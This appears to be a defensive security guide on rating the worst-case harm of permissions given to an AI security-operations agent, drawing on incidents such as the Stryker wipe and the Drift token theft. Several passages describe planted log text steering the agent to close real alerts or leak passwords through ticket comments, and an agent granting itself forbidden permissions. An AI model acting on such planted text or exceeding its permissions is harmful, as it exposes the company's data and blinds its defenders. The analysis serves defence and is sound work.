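Companies usually prepare for administrator lockouts by keeping emergency accounts, and the example company has two. These accounts help only if the agent's permissions don't cover them and the automatic lockout rules don't apply to them. They also shouldn't depend on a system that the same outage could stop, such as the domain controllers. Their exemption from the usual defences makes them attractive to attackers, so the company should keep their credentials offline and raise an alert whenever anyone uses them.

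An emergency account is of little use without a connected computer to sign in from, so the company also needs a few machines, and a route to the security console, that the agent can't cut off. Some tools let the company list computers to exclude from isolation. Alert Logic's *Configure Simple Response for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* puts this step first in its instructions for automatic isolation, but marks it as optional.

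### Isolating the whole company

Suppose a thief steals the agent's token and isolates all 5,000 laptops and 400 servers at the example company. The figures below are illustrative, except for Microsoft's limit on commands.

If ten technicians work in parallel and each needs ten minutes per machine, they release 60 machines an hour. Releasing all 5,400 takes 90 hours, which is nearly four days around the clock or more than eleven eight-hour days. Microsoft's release scripts expire after 72 hours, so even technicians working around the clock would need new scripts for the last 1,080 machines if they had downloaded every script at the start.

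A bulk release is much faster if it works. Microsoft allows a program to send 100 release commands a minute and 1,500 an hour, so releasing 5,400 machines takes 3.6 hours at a steady rate. If a cap limited the thief to isolating five laptops per incident, the technicians could release them within ten minutes. The table lists five minutes, based on the technicians' average rate.

| Scenario | Machines isolated | Time to release them all | Machine-hours lost during the release |
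|---|---|---|---|
| Release by hand, 60 an hour | 5,400 | 90 hours | 243,000 |
| Bulk release, 1,500 an hour | 5,400 | 3.6 hours | 9,720 |
| Cap of five laptops, release by hand | 5 | 5 minutes | Less than 1 |

The last column assumes that the average machine waits half the total time. In practice, the company would release the servers first, which would take under seven hours at 60 an hour. Some work could resume long before the last laptop was back.

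The bulk-release figure assumes that every machine can receive its release command. If a proxy or VPN blocked the command on a tenth of them, the technicians would have to release 540 machines by hand, which would take nine hours. A company that has never tested its bulk release should plan for the 90 hours it would take to release every machine by hand.

The same limits apply to isolation commands, so the thief would need more than three hours to isolate every machine, but could isolate 1,500 in the first 15 minutes. The company has to cancel the token before it starts releasing machines, or the thief can isolate them again. It also has to deal with pending commands, because Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline device for up to three days. A laptop that was off on Friday evening could lose its connection when its owner opens it on Monday.

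Companies worry about such outages. In *Prevent Mass Isolation While Allowing Single Endpoint Isolation* (Elsherif), a customer with 700 endpoints asks the security company Huntress for a way to block mass isolation while still allowing individual machines to be isolated.

A cap of five laptops per incident needs a daily limit as well, since a thief who could open 1,000 incidents could isolate all 5,000 laptops. The cap also applies during real attacks, so if ransomware is spreading across 200 laptops, the agent can isolate five and must ask a person about the other 195.

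### Wrongful isolations on record

There seems to be no public case of an AI agent, or a thief with an agent's token, wrongly isolating a whole organisation, although attackers erased devices in bulk at the medical technology company Stryker. In documented cases, security software has wrongly isolated groups of machines after a false detection.

SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) describes an incident on 2 February. An outside reputation feed, which rates files as safe or dangerous, misclassified a harmless file. This set off alerts in several regions and, for some customers whose policies allowed it, put devices in network quarantine. SentinelOne declared the incident resolved just under four hours after its first public notice. The case shows that one bad input can isolate machines at several companies at once, but SentinelOne did not report how many devices were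 isolated.

Mechdyne's *Rapid response to security incident* describes a similar event from a service provider's perspective. On a New Year's Day, Microsoft released a Defender update that flagged a legitimate file from N-able, a maker of remote management software. SentinelOne's product then quarantined the file on computers that Mechdyne managed and isolated them from the network. Mechdyne could still reach the computers through one port left open for remote management, but it kept them isolated until N-able confirmed that nobody had tampered with the file, because the alert might have been the first sign of a real attack on N-able's customers.

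A wrongful isolation can look just like a justified one until somebody checks the evidence. The 3.6 hours for a bulk release should therefore be counted from when the company decides that release is safe, which may be well after it notices the outage.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

The best-documented mass lockout began when Microsoft tried to protect some users whose refresh tokens it had mistakenly recorded in its internal logs. A refresh token lets an app renew its access without asking the user to sign in again, so anyone who copied one from the logs might have been able to use it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces the explanation that Microsoft's support staff sent to customers. Microsoft discovered on Friday 18 April that it was logging the tokens themselves instead of only metadata about them. It corrected the logging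 and invalidated the tokens, and said it had no indication of unauthorised access to them.

Invalidating the tokens should only have made people sign in again, but in the process Microsoft also generated false alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. The alerts appeared in Entra ID Protection, which assesses how likely it is that an attacker has taken over an account. Many organisations have rules that automatically block high-risk accounts, and those rules locked the users out. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) notes that the lockouts also affected people who signed in without passwords, which pointed to a false alarm.

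Administrators first blamed a new application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems minutes before the alerts. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security problems, said a new Microsoft feature was locking accounts whose passwords it had flagged as compromised. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) also reported this suspicion. *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* later gave Microsoft's explanation.

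The early reports were probably right that MACE was involved and wrong that a faulty new detector of leaked passwords had caused the problem. The audit log that Office 365 for IT Pros examined shows that, less than two minutes after the application appeared, MACE changed the date from which the author's refresh tokens were valid. That fits Microsoft's account of invalidating tokens. However, Microsoft dates the alerts to 20 April, while the audit log and the first complaints put the problem on Saturday 19 April.

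Customers had to work much of this out themselves. One wrote in a discussion thread that Microsoft had blamed a regional outage, although nobody had reported one, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025). A Microsoft spokesperson then confirmed to TechRadar that it had generated the alerts by mistake.

Microsoft has given no total for the lockouts, saying only that the logging affected a small percentage of users. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros lost access to one account, and an administrator quoted by TechRadar lost about half a dozen. Early press reports, including Apostol's, repeated larger claims from the discussion thread that about a third of one provider's accounts were locked and that there were more than 20,000 notifications. Nobody appears to have verified either figure, and a notification does not necessarily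 mean that an account was locked.

Administrators who could still sign in could restore access by marking a user as safe or resetting the password. A SOC agent could have made recovery harder by disabling the accounts in response to the leaked-credential alerts. Marking the users as safe would then have cleared the risk but left the accounts disabled, and someone would have had to find and reverse the agent's actions separately.

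### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing on startup and couldn't download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

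The failure is a useful measure of how far a fault in security software can reach, but a poor estimate of what a stolen isolation permission could do. The cause was a fault in software that thousands of organisations had installed, not a misused permission, so no limit on an agent's account would have prevented it. A company's isolation permission normally reaches only that company's devices, and they keep running while isolated. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that a service provider runs for many customers with a single token, which could isolate all of their devices.

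### When an attacker plants the evidence

An attacker may be able to cause an outage without the agent's token, by making healthy machines or accounts look compromised so that the defender disconnects or disables them. An agent that reads logs is vulnerable to this even if it resists every prompt injection, because the planted entries contain false evidence and no instructions. The agent responds to that evidence as its owners intended.

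In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS Institute student paper, Enriquez (2026) tested Microsoft's automatic attack disruption by simulating an intruder in several of the 18 user accounts on a test network. Once Defender detected an attack with enough confidence, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes the experiment.

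The experiment shows that Defender, as Enriquez had set it up, would disable the last administrator along with everyone else. The test covered only 18 accounts, so it doesn't show that an attacker could lock out a company with 5,500 accounts. The intruder's activity was also simulated rather than invented from nothing, so an attacker copying the method would already need some access to the network.

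Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on because even a few more minutes of a real attack can do serious damage. It said customers can exclude chosen users and devices and reverse any automatic action. Microsoft also says that before releasing detectors widely, it tests them without letting them act, to keep false alarms low. That should help with honest errors, but less with someone who deliberately produces the behaviour the detectors look for. Customers can reverse an action only if they still have an account that can sign in, so the exclusions have to be in place beforehand.

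Automatic containment can also confuse the people who have to respond. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts mistook Defender's actions for an attack spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. An attacker who caused such an outage on purpose could use the confusion to delay the response to a real intrusion elsewhere.

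More convincing evidence is a weak reason to let an agent act on an important system, because an attacker can fake it. In Addington's threat model, an attacker may give a malicious machine a name such as "backup-server-01" to make it look internal, and some of the test incidents use forged logs that implicate the organisation's own systems. It is safer to look up the target in a list that the attacker can't edit. If the target is a domain controller, the agent should not act on it, however bad the logs look. This rule also helps an intruder who has taken over a domain controller, so a person has to be available to decide quickly whether to act.

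## What can be lost through permissions to wipe devices, run commands or change detection rules?

An isolated laptop keeps its files and programs, so releasing it ends most of the harm. Other permissions allow damage that is harder to undo. A wipe command erases a device, and permission to run remote commands lets the holder do almost anything to the device, including erasing it. Changing security tools' settings destroys very little in itself, but it can keep the team from noticing an intruder who steals or destroys a great deal.

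### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased computers and phones at Stryker, a maker of surgical equipment and implants with more than 53,000 employees. The company managed these devices with Microsoft Intune, and the attackers apparently used Intune's remote wipe command on devices that were in use. A group called Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry ran the group's websites.

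According to press reports summarised by the security company SOCRadar, the attackers compromised an administrator's account, created a new account with the Global Administrator role and then used Intune's wipe function. Stryker has not confirmed that sequence, but there is better evidence that the attackers misused Intune. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) issued an alert about similar attacks that misuse legitimate device management software, and told organisations to secure Intune, in part by requiring a second administrator to approve wipes. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert. Researchers at Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had probably reached the Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

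Stryker at first reported no sign of malware. It corrected this in the 23 March entry of its *Customer Updates* (2026), reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread. The Justice Department calls the incident a "destructive malware attack", but Stryker does not describe the file as erasing devices, so the wipe command probably erased them.

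Employees in Ireland reported that the wipe also erased everything on the personal phones of people who had Outlook on them, according to *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), an account by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A team listing the devices a wipe permission can erase should therefore include any phones that staff own and have enrolled for work.

Stryker could not process orders, manufacture or ship normally. Its electronic ordering systems went down, and sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Late shipments forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed custom-made implants. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering system.

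Some of the medical harm involved systems that the attackers never touched, so a count of erased devices leaves it out. Stryker said that LIFENET, a service that ambulance crews use to send heart readings to hospitals, was working normally, but some hospitals disconnected from Stryker because they feared being attacked too. According to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*, US prosecutors said that clinicians in Maryland had to use radio and verbal descriptions instead, and that the attack interfered with emergency care in some cases.

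Recovery took about three weeks. On 23 March Stryker was still bringing critical production lines back, and its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later said manufacturing was fully operational as of the week of 1 April, according to MarketBeat. By 10 April the company had told regulators that it had restored operations worldwide (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack, no material impact expected*).

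The financial loss was smaller than one might expect from the disruption. *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026) reports first-quarter sales of $6.02 billion, about 5% below analysts' expectations but 2.6% above the year before. Stryker called the effect on the quarter material but kept its full-year forecast because it expected to make most of the lost sales later. The attack still rates high for availability on the FIPS 199 scale because Stryker temporarily couldn't perform some of its primary functions.

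### How many devices the attackers erased

Published counts of the affected devices and systems differ by a factor of more than two. Handala claimed more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems, along with closed offices in 79 countries and 50 terabytes of stolen data. The news site BleepingComputer cited a source familiar with the investigation, who said nearly 80,000 devices were wiped between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports both accounts. Neither Stryker's updates nor the Justice Department's announcement gives a total.

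Two reports that seem to confirm the higher figure independently probably both rely on Handala's own claim. The Record states the figure as fact without naming a source. Mishcon de Reya first attributes it to Handala, then repeats it as fact later in the same article.

The lower figure of 80,000 devices is better supported than Handala's 200,000, although it rests on one anonymous source. That source had some knowledge of the investigation, whereas Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The lower figure also fits the size of the company better, since it works out to about 1.5 devices per employee rather than nearly four. Handala may have counted servers and other systems that Intune didn't manage, but nobody has shown that the attackers erased them.

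Even the lower figure averages 444 devices a minute. At that rate, a thief would erase the example company's 5,000 laptops in just over 11 minutes.

The attackers who wiped devices at Stryker reportedly had a Global Administrator account, which gave them far more access than the wipe required. If the example company gave its agent an uncapped permission to wipe laptops, someone who stole the agent's token could wipe them all without first taking over an administrator account.

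Rebuilding a laptop takes longer than releasing one from isolation. If each rebuild takes 30 minutes of a technician's time, the same ten technicians working in parallel would finish 20 laptops an hour and all 5,000 in 250 hours, or just over six working weeks. It would take much less time if staff could set up their own laptops, but that depends on the sign-in and device management systems still working. The company should also find out whether a wipe command sent to a switched-off laptop stays pending. If it does, cancelling the agent's token won't stop the wipe, and an administrator has to cancel the command as well.

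### Running commands remotely

Many EDR products let an analyst open a command line on a remote machine to look for signs of an intruder or repair damage. The software that runs the commands usually has full system rights, because it must be able to inspect and stop any program. With those rights, a command can read any file the machine can read, change any setting, install a program or delete the logs.

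A permission to run commands covers anything someone can write as a command, so nobody can list every operation it allows. The EDR product passes the command along without analyzing its effects. The row therefore has to be rated by everything the endpoint software can do on every machine it reaches. At the example company, those machines include the 12 Tier-0 servers, and whoever controls a domain controller can take over the accounts of the whole Windows network.

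Permission to run commands can also let an agent do what other rows in the table cover. If a company refuses its agent permission to wipe devices but lets it run remote commands to collect evidence, the agent could still use those commands to erase a machine. Some products can restrict an account to prepared scripts. Permission to run only a script that lists open network connections deserves a much lower rating, but only if the agent can't edit the script or pass it text that the machine would run as a command.

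Criminals have used this function against its owners. CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with the FBI, describes a group that targets large companies and their help desks, often by impersonating staff on the phone. After getting in, the group used EDR tools already installed on victims' networks to open remote command lines, run commands and gain further access. It didn't have to bring its own software for this, and the victims' defences were set up to trust those tools.

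When CISA and its partners updated the advisory in July 2025, they dropped the sentence about victims' EDR tools. The omission may only reflect what investigators had seen recently, since the update also says that the group often changes its methods. The same month, Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025), which calls the group Octo Tempest, still listed EDR and management tools among what the group exploits.

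### Deleting files and cloud resources

An agent that finds malware on a laptop may need to delete the file. The permission to do this usually allows deleting any file, so the worst case depends on which machines it covers and which files matter most there. On the example company's database servers, an attacker would delete the order records. If the last backup finished at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at 5 p.m., the company would lose 15 hours of orders even if it restored the backup perfectly.

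An honest mistake can also affect many machines at once. To remove malware from every machine, a team often identifies the file by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. If the agent mistakenly uses the fingerprint of a harmless component that the order system shares with other programs, the deletion removes that component from every machine that has it. Staff can reinstall it, but every program that needs it may fail until they do.

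The same permission exists for cloud systems, where deleting a resource can mean deleting a whole server or its storage. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks, driven by AI agents, that used compromised service principals, the accounts programs use to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. The attackers surveyed their victims' cloud systems, deleted resources and tried to obtain more credentials. A SOC agent that works in Microsoft's cloud may well sign in through such an account, so stolen credentials are a realistic starting point for its worst case.

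### Changing the defences

A SOC constantly adjusts its tools. An analyst who gets 50 false alarms a day about a backup program will add an exclusion, which makes the EDR software ignore that program. Teams also rewrite detection rules, uninstall sensors from old machines and close alerts that turn out to be harmless. An agent could take over much of this tedious work, and most of the permissions involved look safe because nothing stops working when somebody uses them.

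| Change | What staff see at the time | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Add an exclusion | Fewer false alarms | A program or folder that the security software ignores |
| Switch off or edit a detection rule | Fewer alerts, or no difference | A method that no longer raises an alarm |
| Remove a sensor | One machine stops reporting, as it would if someone had switched it off | A machine on which nobody records what happens |
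| Close an alert | A shorter queue | A warning that nobody investigates |
| Delete logs | Nothing, until somebody searches for them | An intrusion that nobody can reconstruct |

The worst case for each row is an intrusion that goes undetected, so the levels have to be based on what an intruder could do in the meantime. An exclusion can be rated high even though it lets nobody in by itself, because the procedure assumes that an attacker chooses the change, and an attacker who adds an exclusion presumably has something to hide.

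Microsoft describes such a case from its work with a victim of the same criminal group. The intruders found credentials for the company's EDR product and changed its settings to let known ransomware run. The product still raised alerts, but nobody dealt with them because the company wasn't watching the EDR platform closely enough. The intruders then used the company's own device management system to install the ransomware on all its systems. The settings change destroyed nothing itself, but without it the EDR product could have blocked the ransomware.

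Microsoft reports, in a post reproduced on the website Vulners, that the group also took over security staff's accounts and used them to turn off security products. An agent with permission to change those products would be a similar target. Because such an agent makes routine changes at all hours, a malicious change from its account would stand out less.

The permission to close alerts may be the easiest of the five to underestimate. Closing an alert changes no machine or setting, and many teams would hand over this task first. Suppose the example company's agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst checks a random 20 of them. If an attacker gets the agent to close the five alerts that would reveal an intrusion, there is about a 90% chance that none of the five is in the sample. The planted log text described earlier could be enough, because the attacker only has to make a real warning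 look routine.

Checking more alerts raises the chance of catching the attacker only slowly. With a sample of 100, the attacker would still escape notice about 59% of the time. The analyst would do better to check every closed alert that involves a Tier-0 asset or an administrator's account, and to sample the rest.

### Why time to detection needs its own entry

The harm from an exclusion depends mostly on how long it stays in place, since nobody will delete it until they know about it. The matrix needs an entry for that duration. A row that recorded only reversibility would make an exclusion look almost harmless, because deleting one takes seconds.

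Suppose the example company reviews its exclusions every three months, and an attacker adds one the day after a review. If the attacker copies 50 gigabytes a night from a server that the exclusion covers, they could take 4.5 terabytes in 90 nights. If someone learned of the new exclusion within a day, the same permission and command would lead to a loss of about 50 gigabytes.

The record of a change can also expire before anyone notices the change, even if the attacker deletes nothing. If the company keeps the EDR product's change log for 60 days, the entry showing who added the exclusion will have expired a month before the next review. The reviewers would find an exclusion that nobody remembers and could not tell whether a colleague, the agent or an intruder had created it.

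A wipe is at the other extreme, because employees notice when their laptops go blank. At Stryker, they noticed the same night. Working out what else the attackers had done took longer, and Stryker didn't publicly correct its statement about malware until 12 days after the attack. The row for a destructive permission may therefore need two times, one for noticing the damage and a longer one for learning how it happened.

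Attackers try to stay ahead of the teams that discover them. In the 2025 advisory, CISA reports that Scattered Spider searches victims' email and chat for any mention of its intrusion and often joins the calls on which staff plan their response. If the agent posts its findings in a chat channel the intruder can read, the discovery may give the team little advantage.

### What backups and logs can restore

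The three groups of permissions differ in what the team has left to work with after misuse. The team can restore data and settings from a backup or stored copy, but can use a log entry only to find out what to repair.

| Loss | What a backup or stored copy restores | What a log entry shows | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped laptop | Files that also exist elsewhere | Who sent the command, and to which devices | Files kept only on the laptop, and any evidence there |
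| Deleted server data | The data as it was at the last backup | Possibly which files, and when | Everything added since the last backup |
| Misuse of remote commands | Clean versions of the machines | The commands, unless the attacker erased them | The secrecy of whatever the attacker copied |
| Exclusion or changed rule | The old settings | What changed, and when | The warnings that didn't come in time |
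| Removed sensor | The sensor, once someone reinstalls it | When the machine stopped reporting | Whatever happened while nothing was recording |
| Wrongly closed alert | The alert, if someone reopens it | Who closed it, and the reason given | The time that the intruder gained |
| Deleted logs | The logs, if a second copy exists | That a gap exists | What the missing entries contained |

If someone switches off a detection rule, the sensor still records what programs do, so the team can later run the corrected rule over the stored records and find what it missed. If someone removes the sensor, there may be no records to search. When a team adds an exclusion, some products keep recording the activity they no longer block, while others ignore it altogether. The team should check which applies to its product before it fills in the row.

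The table also holds only if the backups survive. CISA recommends keeping them offline and separate from the original data, protecting them against alteration and testing at least once a year that they can be restored. It also lists backups among what Scattered Spider looks for inside a network. An agent that can run commands on the backup server could destroy the originals and the copies in the same minute, which would leave the second column empty for the first three rows. Logs need the same separation. A copy in a store that the agent's account can't change protects them much better than a longer retention period in the tool the agent controls.

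### Evidence lost in a well-meant response

The agent can also destroy evidence while doing its job properly. Suppose it finds malware on a laptop in the finance department, wipes the laptop and closes the incident. This removes the malware, but the intruder had already copied a password from the laptop and used it to open a file server. Wiping the disk erased the best clues to how the intruder got in and what they took.

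The company may then be unable to tell whether customers' data was stolen. It might have to warn all its customers instead of 50, or it might miss the second machine and the intruder could return within a week. At first, nobody would consider the wipe a mistake, because it removed the intended threat.

Milder actions can also destroy evidence. Restarting a computer clears its memory, and some malware keeps everything it needs there and leaves little on the disk. Deleting a malicious file prevents analysts from studying it to learn which addresses it contacts, or searching for the same file on other machines, unless someone has kept a copy or its fingerprint. Quarantine keeps a copy for a while, which is one reason to prefer it to deletion.

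Isolation is usually the better first step because it cuts the intruder's connection and leaves the disk and memory intact. An analyst can then copy both before anyone cleans the machine. For common malware on an ordinary laptop, a team might reasonably decide that the evidence isn't worth the analyst's time. If ransomware is encrypting files, stopping it immediately matters more than preserving the contents of memory. Evidence from servers and administrators' machines is nearly always worth keeping, and an agent is poorly equipped to judge the exceptions because it has to decide before the investigation's findings are available.

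Loss of evidence is easy to leave out of a matrix because it does not clearly belong to any of the three kinds of harm. It fits best under integrity, because it destroys a record that others rely on. The worst-case column should list it for the permissions to wipe, delete files and run commands, so that whoever decides on these permissions knows that even correct use can destroy evidence.

### The rows at the example company

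The company rates each permission as its tools grant it, before any limits are applied. It backs up its servers nightly but not its laptops, and it reviews its security settings every three months. The times are the company's own estimates.

| Permission | Worst-case harm | Levels | Blast radius | Reversibility | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe devices | Staff lose their laptops, the files stored only there, and the evidence on them | Confidentiality low; integrity and availability high | 5,000 laptops and any enrolled personal phones | Six weeks to rebuild; local files gone | Minutes |
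| Run remote commands | An attacker controls every machine and copies or destroys anything on it | High for all three | 5,400 machines, including 12 Tier-0 servers | Weeks to rebuild; none for copied data | Minutes for open destruction, possibly never for quiet theft |
| Delete files | Order records and evidence disappear | Confidentiality low; integrity and availability high | 5,400 machines | Back to the last nightly backup for servers; none for laptops | Minutes for the order database, months for files that staff rarely open |
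| Add exclusions | An intruder works unseen in the places that the software ignores | High for all three, through the intrusion | 5,400 machines | Seconds for the setting; none for stolen data | Up to three months |
| Change detection rules | The methods an intruder uses raise no alerts | High for all three, through the intrusion | All systems that the rules cover | Minutes for the rule; the team can search stored records again | Up to three months |
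| Remove sensors | An intruder works on machines that record nothing | High for all three, through the intrusion | 5,400 machines | Hours to days to reinstall; none for missing records | Hours if many vanish, weeks for one laptop |
| Close alerts | Staff never investigate a real intrusion | High for all three, through the intrusion | Every alert in the queue | Seconds to reopen; none for the time lost | Weeks, possibly never |
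| Delete logs | Nobody can tell what an intruder did or took | High for all three, through the intrusion | All stored logs | None without a separate copy | Days for a large gap, possibly never for a few entries |

All eight rows are rated high under the highest-level rule, so the company has to compare them by the last two columns. Those columns also show where a small change would matter most. If a system that the agent can't alter sent an analyst a daily list of new exclusions and rule changes, two of the three-month entries would drop to about a day.

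## What can read-only permissions expose, and which permissions become worse together?

Those eight permissions all let an agent change or destroy something. Read-only permissions carry a different risk. According to Zeltser's guide, broad read access can expose sensitive data, and planted text can make an agent read things its task never required. Teams often treat read-only permissions as safe by comparison because nothing stops working when an agent uses them. The guide's own opening example is an agent that "can read every mailbox safely" but might delete a legitimate message.

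The harm from read-only permissions is disclosure, which may be the hardest harm to reverse. The example company can release an isolated laptop and rebuild a wiped one, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history once a stranger has read it. It can change a stolen password, but only if it knows that somebody has read it.

Some disclosure happens even when the agent works as intended. If the model runs on a provider's computers, whatever the agent reads may go to that provider, as OpenAI's guide notes. A contract normally covers this, but the company should still count the provider among those who can see the data.

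### What an agent can find

| Permission | What it can reveal | A bad case at the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | When and where staff work, which sites they visit, and passwords or tokens that a program recorded by mistake | An employee types a password into the username box, and the sign-in log keeps it |
| Search mailboxes | Contracts, legal advice, private messages and password-reset links | An attacker reads the legal department's advice on a dispute |
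| Collect files | Any document on a machine, and any saved passwords or keys | A file from a domain controller holds password data for every account in the Windows network |
| Capture memory | Whatever the running programs are using, including decrypted documents and open sessions | A capture from an administrator's laptop contains a token that still works |

Careful companies also record secrets by mistake. Microsoft's April 2025 lockouts began with refresh tokens in its internal logs. Memory is harder to clean than logs because a capture copies everything at once, before anyone can remove the sensitive parts. Some products list file collection and memory capture as response actions, so a team that checks only permissions labelled "read" could miss them.

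An intruder who can read a SOC's tickets and alerts can also learn whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, which accounts the team is watching and when it plans to act. The same tickets would help an employee under investigation for theft.

The tools' settings show what the SOC can't see. An attacker who compares the list of all machines with the list of machines that have a sensor learns where activity isn't recorded. The list of exclusions is just as useful, because an attacker who can read it can work in a place the software already ignores instead of adding a new exclusion. The daily list of new exclusions suggested earlier wouldn't reveal this, since no setting has changed.

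### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and the connection used stored tokens. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that someone stole those tokens and used them from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems.

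The thief counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and retrieved details of users and cases. After exporting the data, the thief searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Google concluded that the thief mainly wanted to collect credentials. Support cases are likely to contain them because customers sometimes paste passwords into requests for help.

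Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). That figure is a fair measure of how far one supplier's tokens could reach, but not of how many organisations lost a working credential or how many of those credentials the thief used.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't tell them that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google published its warning on 26 August. Cancelling the tokens stopped the thief from reading more data, but any password the thief had already copied would have kept working until its owner changed it. Customers who relied on Salesloft's first notice had little reason to check for copied passwords.

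The thief had also deleted the query jobs, though the logs of the activity survived. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. But on 28 August Google reported that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, not the companies' other mail accounts.

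Google doesn't describe any manipulation of the chatbot, so this was an ordinary token theft. Google also doesn't say whether the tokens allowed changes to customer records, but the thief didn't need to change any. A SOC agent's token could give access to a similar collection of records. Suppose the example company has 200,000 old tickets and one in 1,000 contains a password that still works. Someone who copied the tickets would have 200 passwords. At 15 minutes each, staff would need 50 hours to change them, plus the time to find them.

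### How specialists rate read-only roles

The Global Reader role in Microsoft's Entra ID lets a user see everything a Global Administrator can see, but not change it. Microsoft labelled the role privileged in an April 2024 list, reproduced in *From User to Entra ID Admin* (Metcalf, 2025). The label fits because Microsoft's definition of a privileged permission, quoted in TrustedSec's *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID*, includes access to restricted data.

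*Securing Identities in the Microsoft Cloud*, a Google Cloud white paper (yuri, Buliga and Rijff, 2025), rates Global Reader as medium risk. It calls the role invaluable for reconnaissance (searching for weaknesses to exploit) but considers it wasteful to protect it as heavily as a Global Administrator. That makes sense if the main fear is that someone will take over the network, but a hospital that fears the release of patient records should probably rate read access by the records it exposes.

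### Reading and sending

So far, each row of the matrix has had its own rating. But an agent's account usually holds several permissions, and an attacker can use all of them. OpenAI's guide recommends testing for this kind of failure, in which approved capabilities combine to produce an unintended effect.

Suppose the example company lets its agent search logs and comment on support tickets, some of which outside suppliers can read. The permission to comment risks little more than a misleading remark by itself, but combined with log search, it can expose company data to outsiders. An attacker who plants text in a log entry might get the agent to search the logs for passwords and post them in a ticket that the attacker can open.

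An agent that can read sensitive data can leak it through almost any permission that sends text outside the organization. When the agent requests a web page to check whether the page is malicious, the URL can contain data. When it uploads a suspicious document to a public scanning service, it shares the document's contents. A team that looked only for permission to send email would miss both routes.

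A thief with the agent's token can read the search results directly, as with the mailboxes, so adding ticket comments doesn't change the worst case for log search. But the combination lets many more people cause that harm, because stealing a token takes some work, while anyone who can reach the company's sign-in page can put text in its logs.

Zeltser applies the stricter of the two autonomy levels to any action that combines two kinds of operation. If sending requires approval, an action that changes a system and also notifies a supplier requires approval too. The rule covers a single command that does both things, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that searches the logs and then comments on a ticket an hour later.

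Zeltser also recommends narrowing what agents can read if they handle untrusted material, and tightening limits such as which destinations they can reach if they also act without approval. The example company could restrict the agent to internal tickets and have it check suspicious addresses against a stored list. The agent could still expose a password to other employees, but an attacker who planted a log entry would find it much harder to get the password out of the company.

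### Changing rules and responding

Many SOCs have automation that isolates a machine whenever a certain alert appears. Suppose the example company doesn't let its agent isolate machines but does let it edit detection rules. If the agent writes a rule that treats the company's web browser as malware, the rule triggers an alert on every laptop and the automation isolates them all. The automation's account sends the isolation commands, so a cap on the agent's account doesn't limit them.

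The same problem arises if the agent may isolate machines by itself only after a high-confidence alert, but can also edit the alert rules, because it can then create the alert it needs. The condition is a useful limit as long as somebody else controls the alerts.

Microsoft's cloud has a similar combination. The security researcher Emilien Socchi ranks its permissions by known attack paths, and a copy of his list on the PowerShell Gallery, a script-sharing site, includes permission to mark accounts as compromised. Many companies have policies that block accounts marked this way. At those companies, someone could lock everyone out by marking every account, even without permission to disable accounts. Microsoft accidentally caused similar lockouts in April 2025, when its false alerts triggered customers' blocking rules.

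To find these cases, a team has to know what its automation does with the agent's output, which the matrix won't show if it lists only the agent's permissions. The row for changing detection rules should name every automatic response those rules can trigger, and its worst case should include the largest outage those responses could cause.

### Granting permissions

An account that can grant any permission can give itself every other permission in the table, including those marked "never granted", so its worst case is the worst case of the whole table. The example company has refused to let its agent run remote commands, but the agent could still run them if it can grant itself that permission.

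Zeltser classes granting a permission as a recoverable change because the agent can revoke it in the same system, but adds that revoking it doesn't undo what the holder did in the meantime. At PocketOS, deleting the production data with the wrong token took nine seconds.

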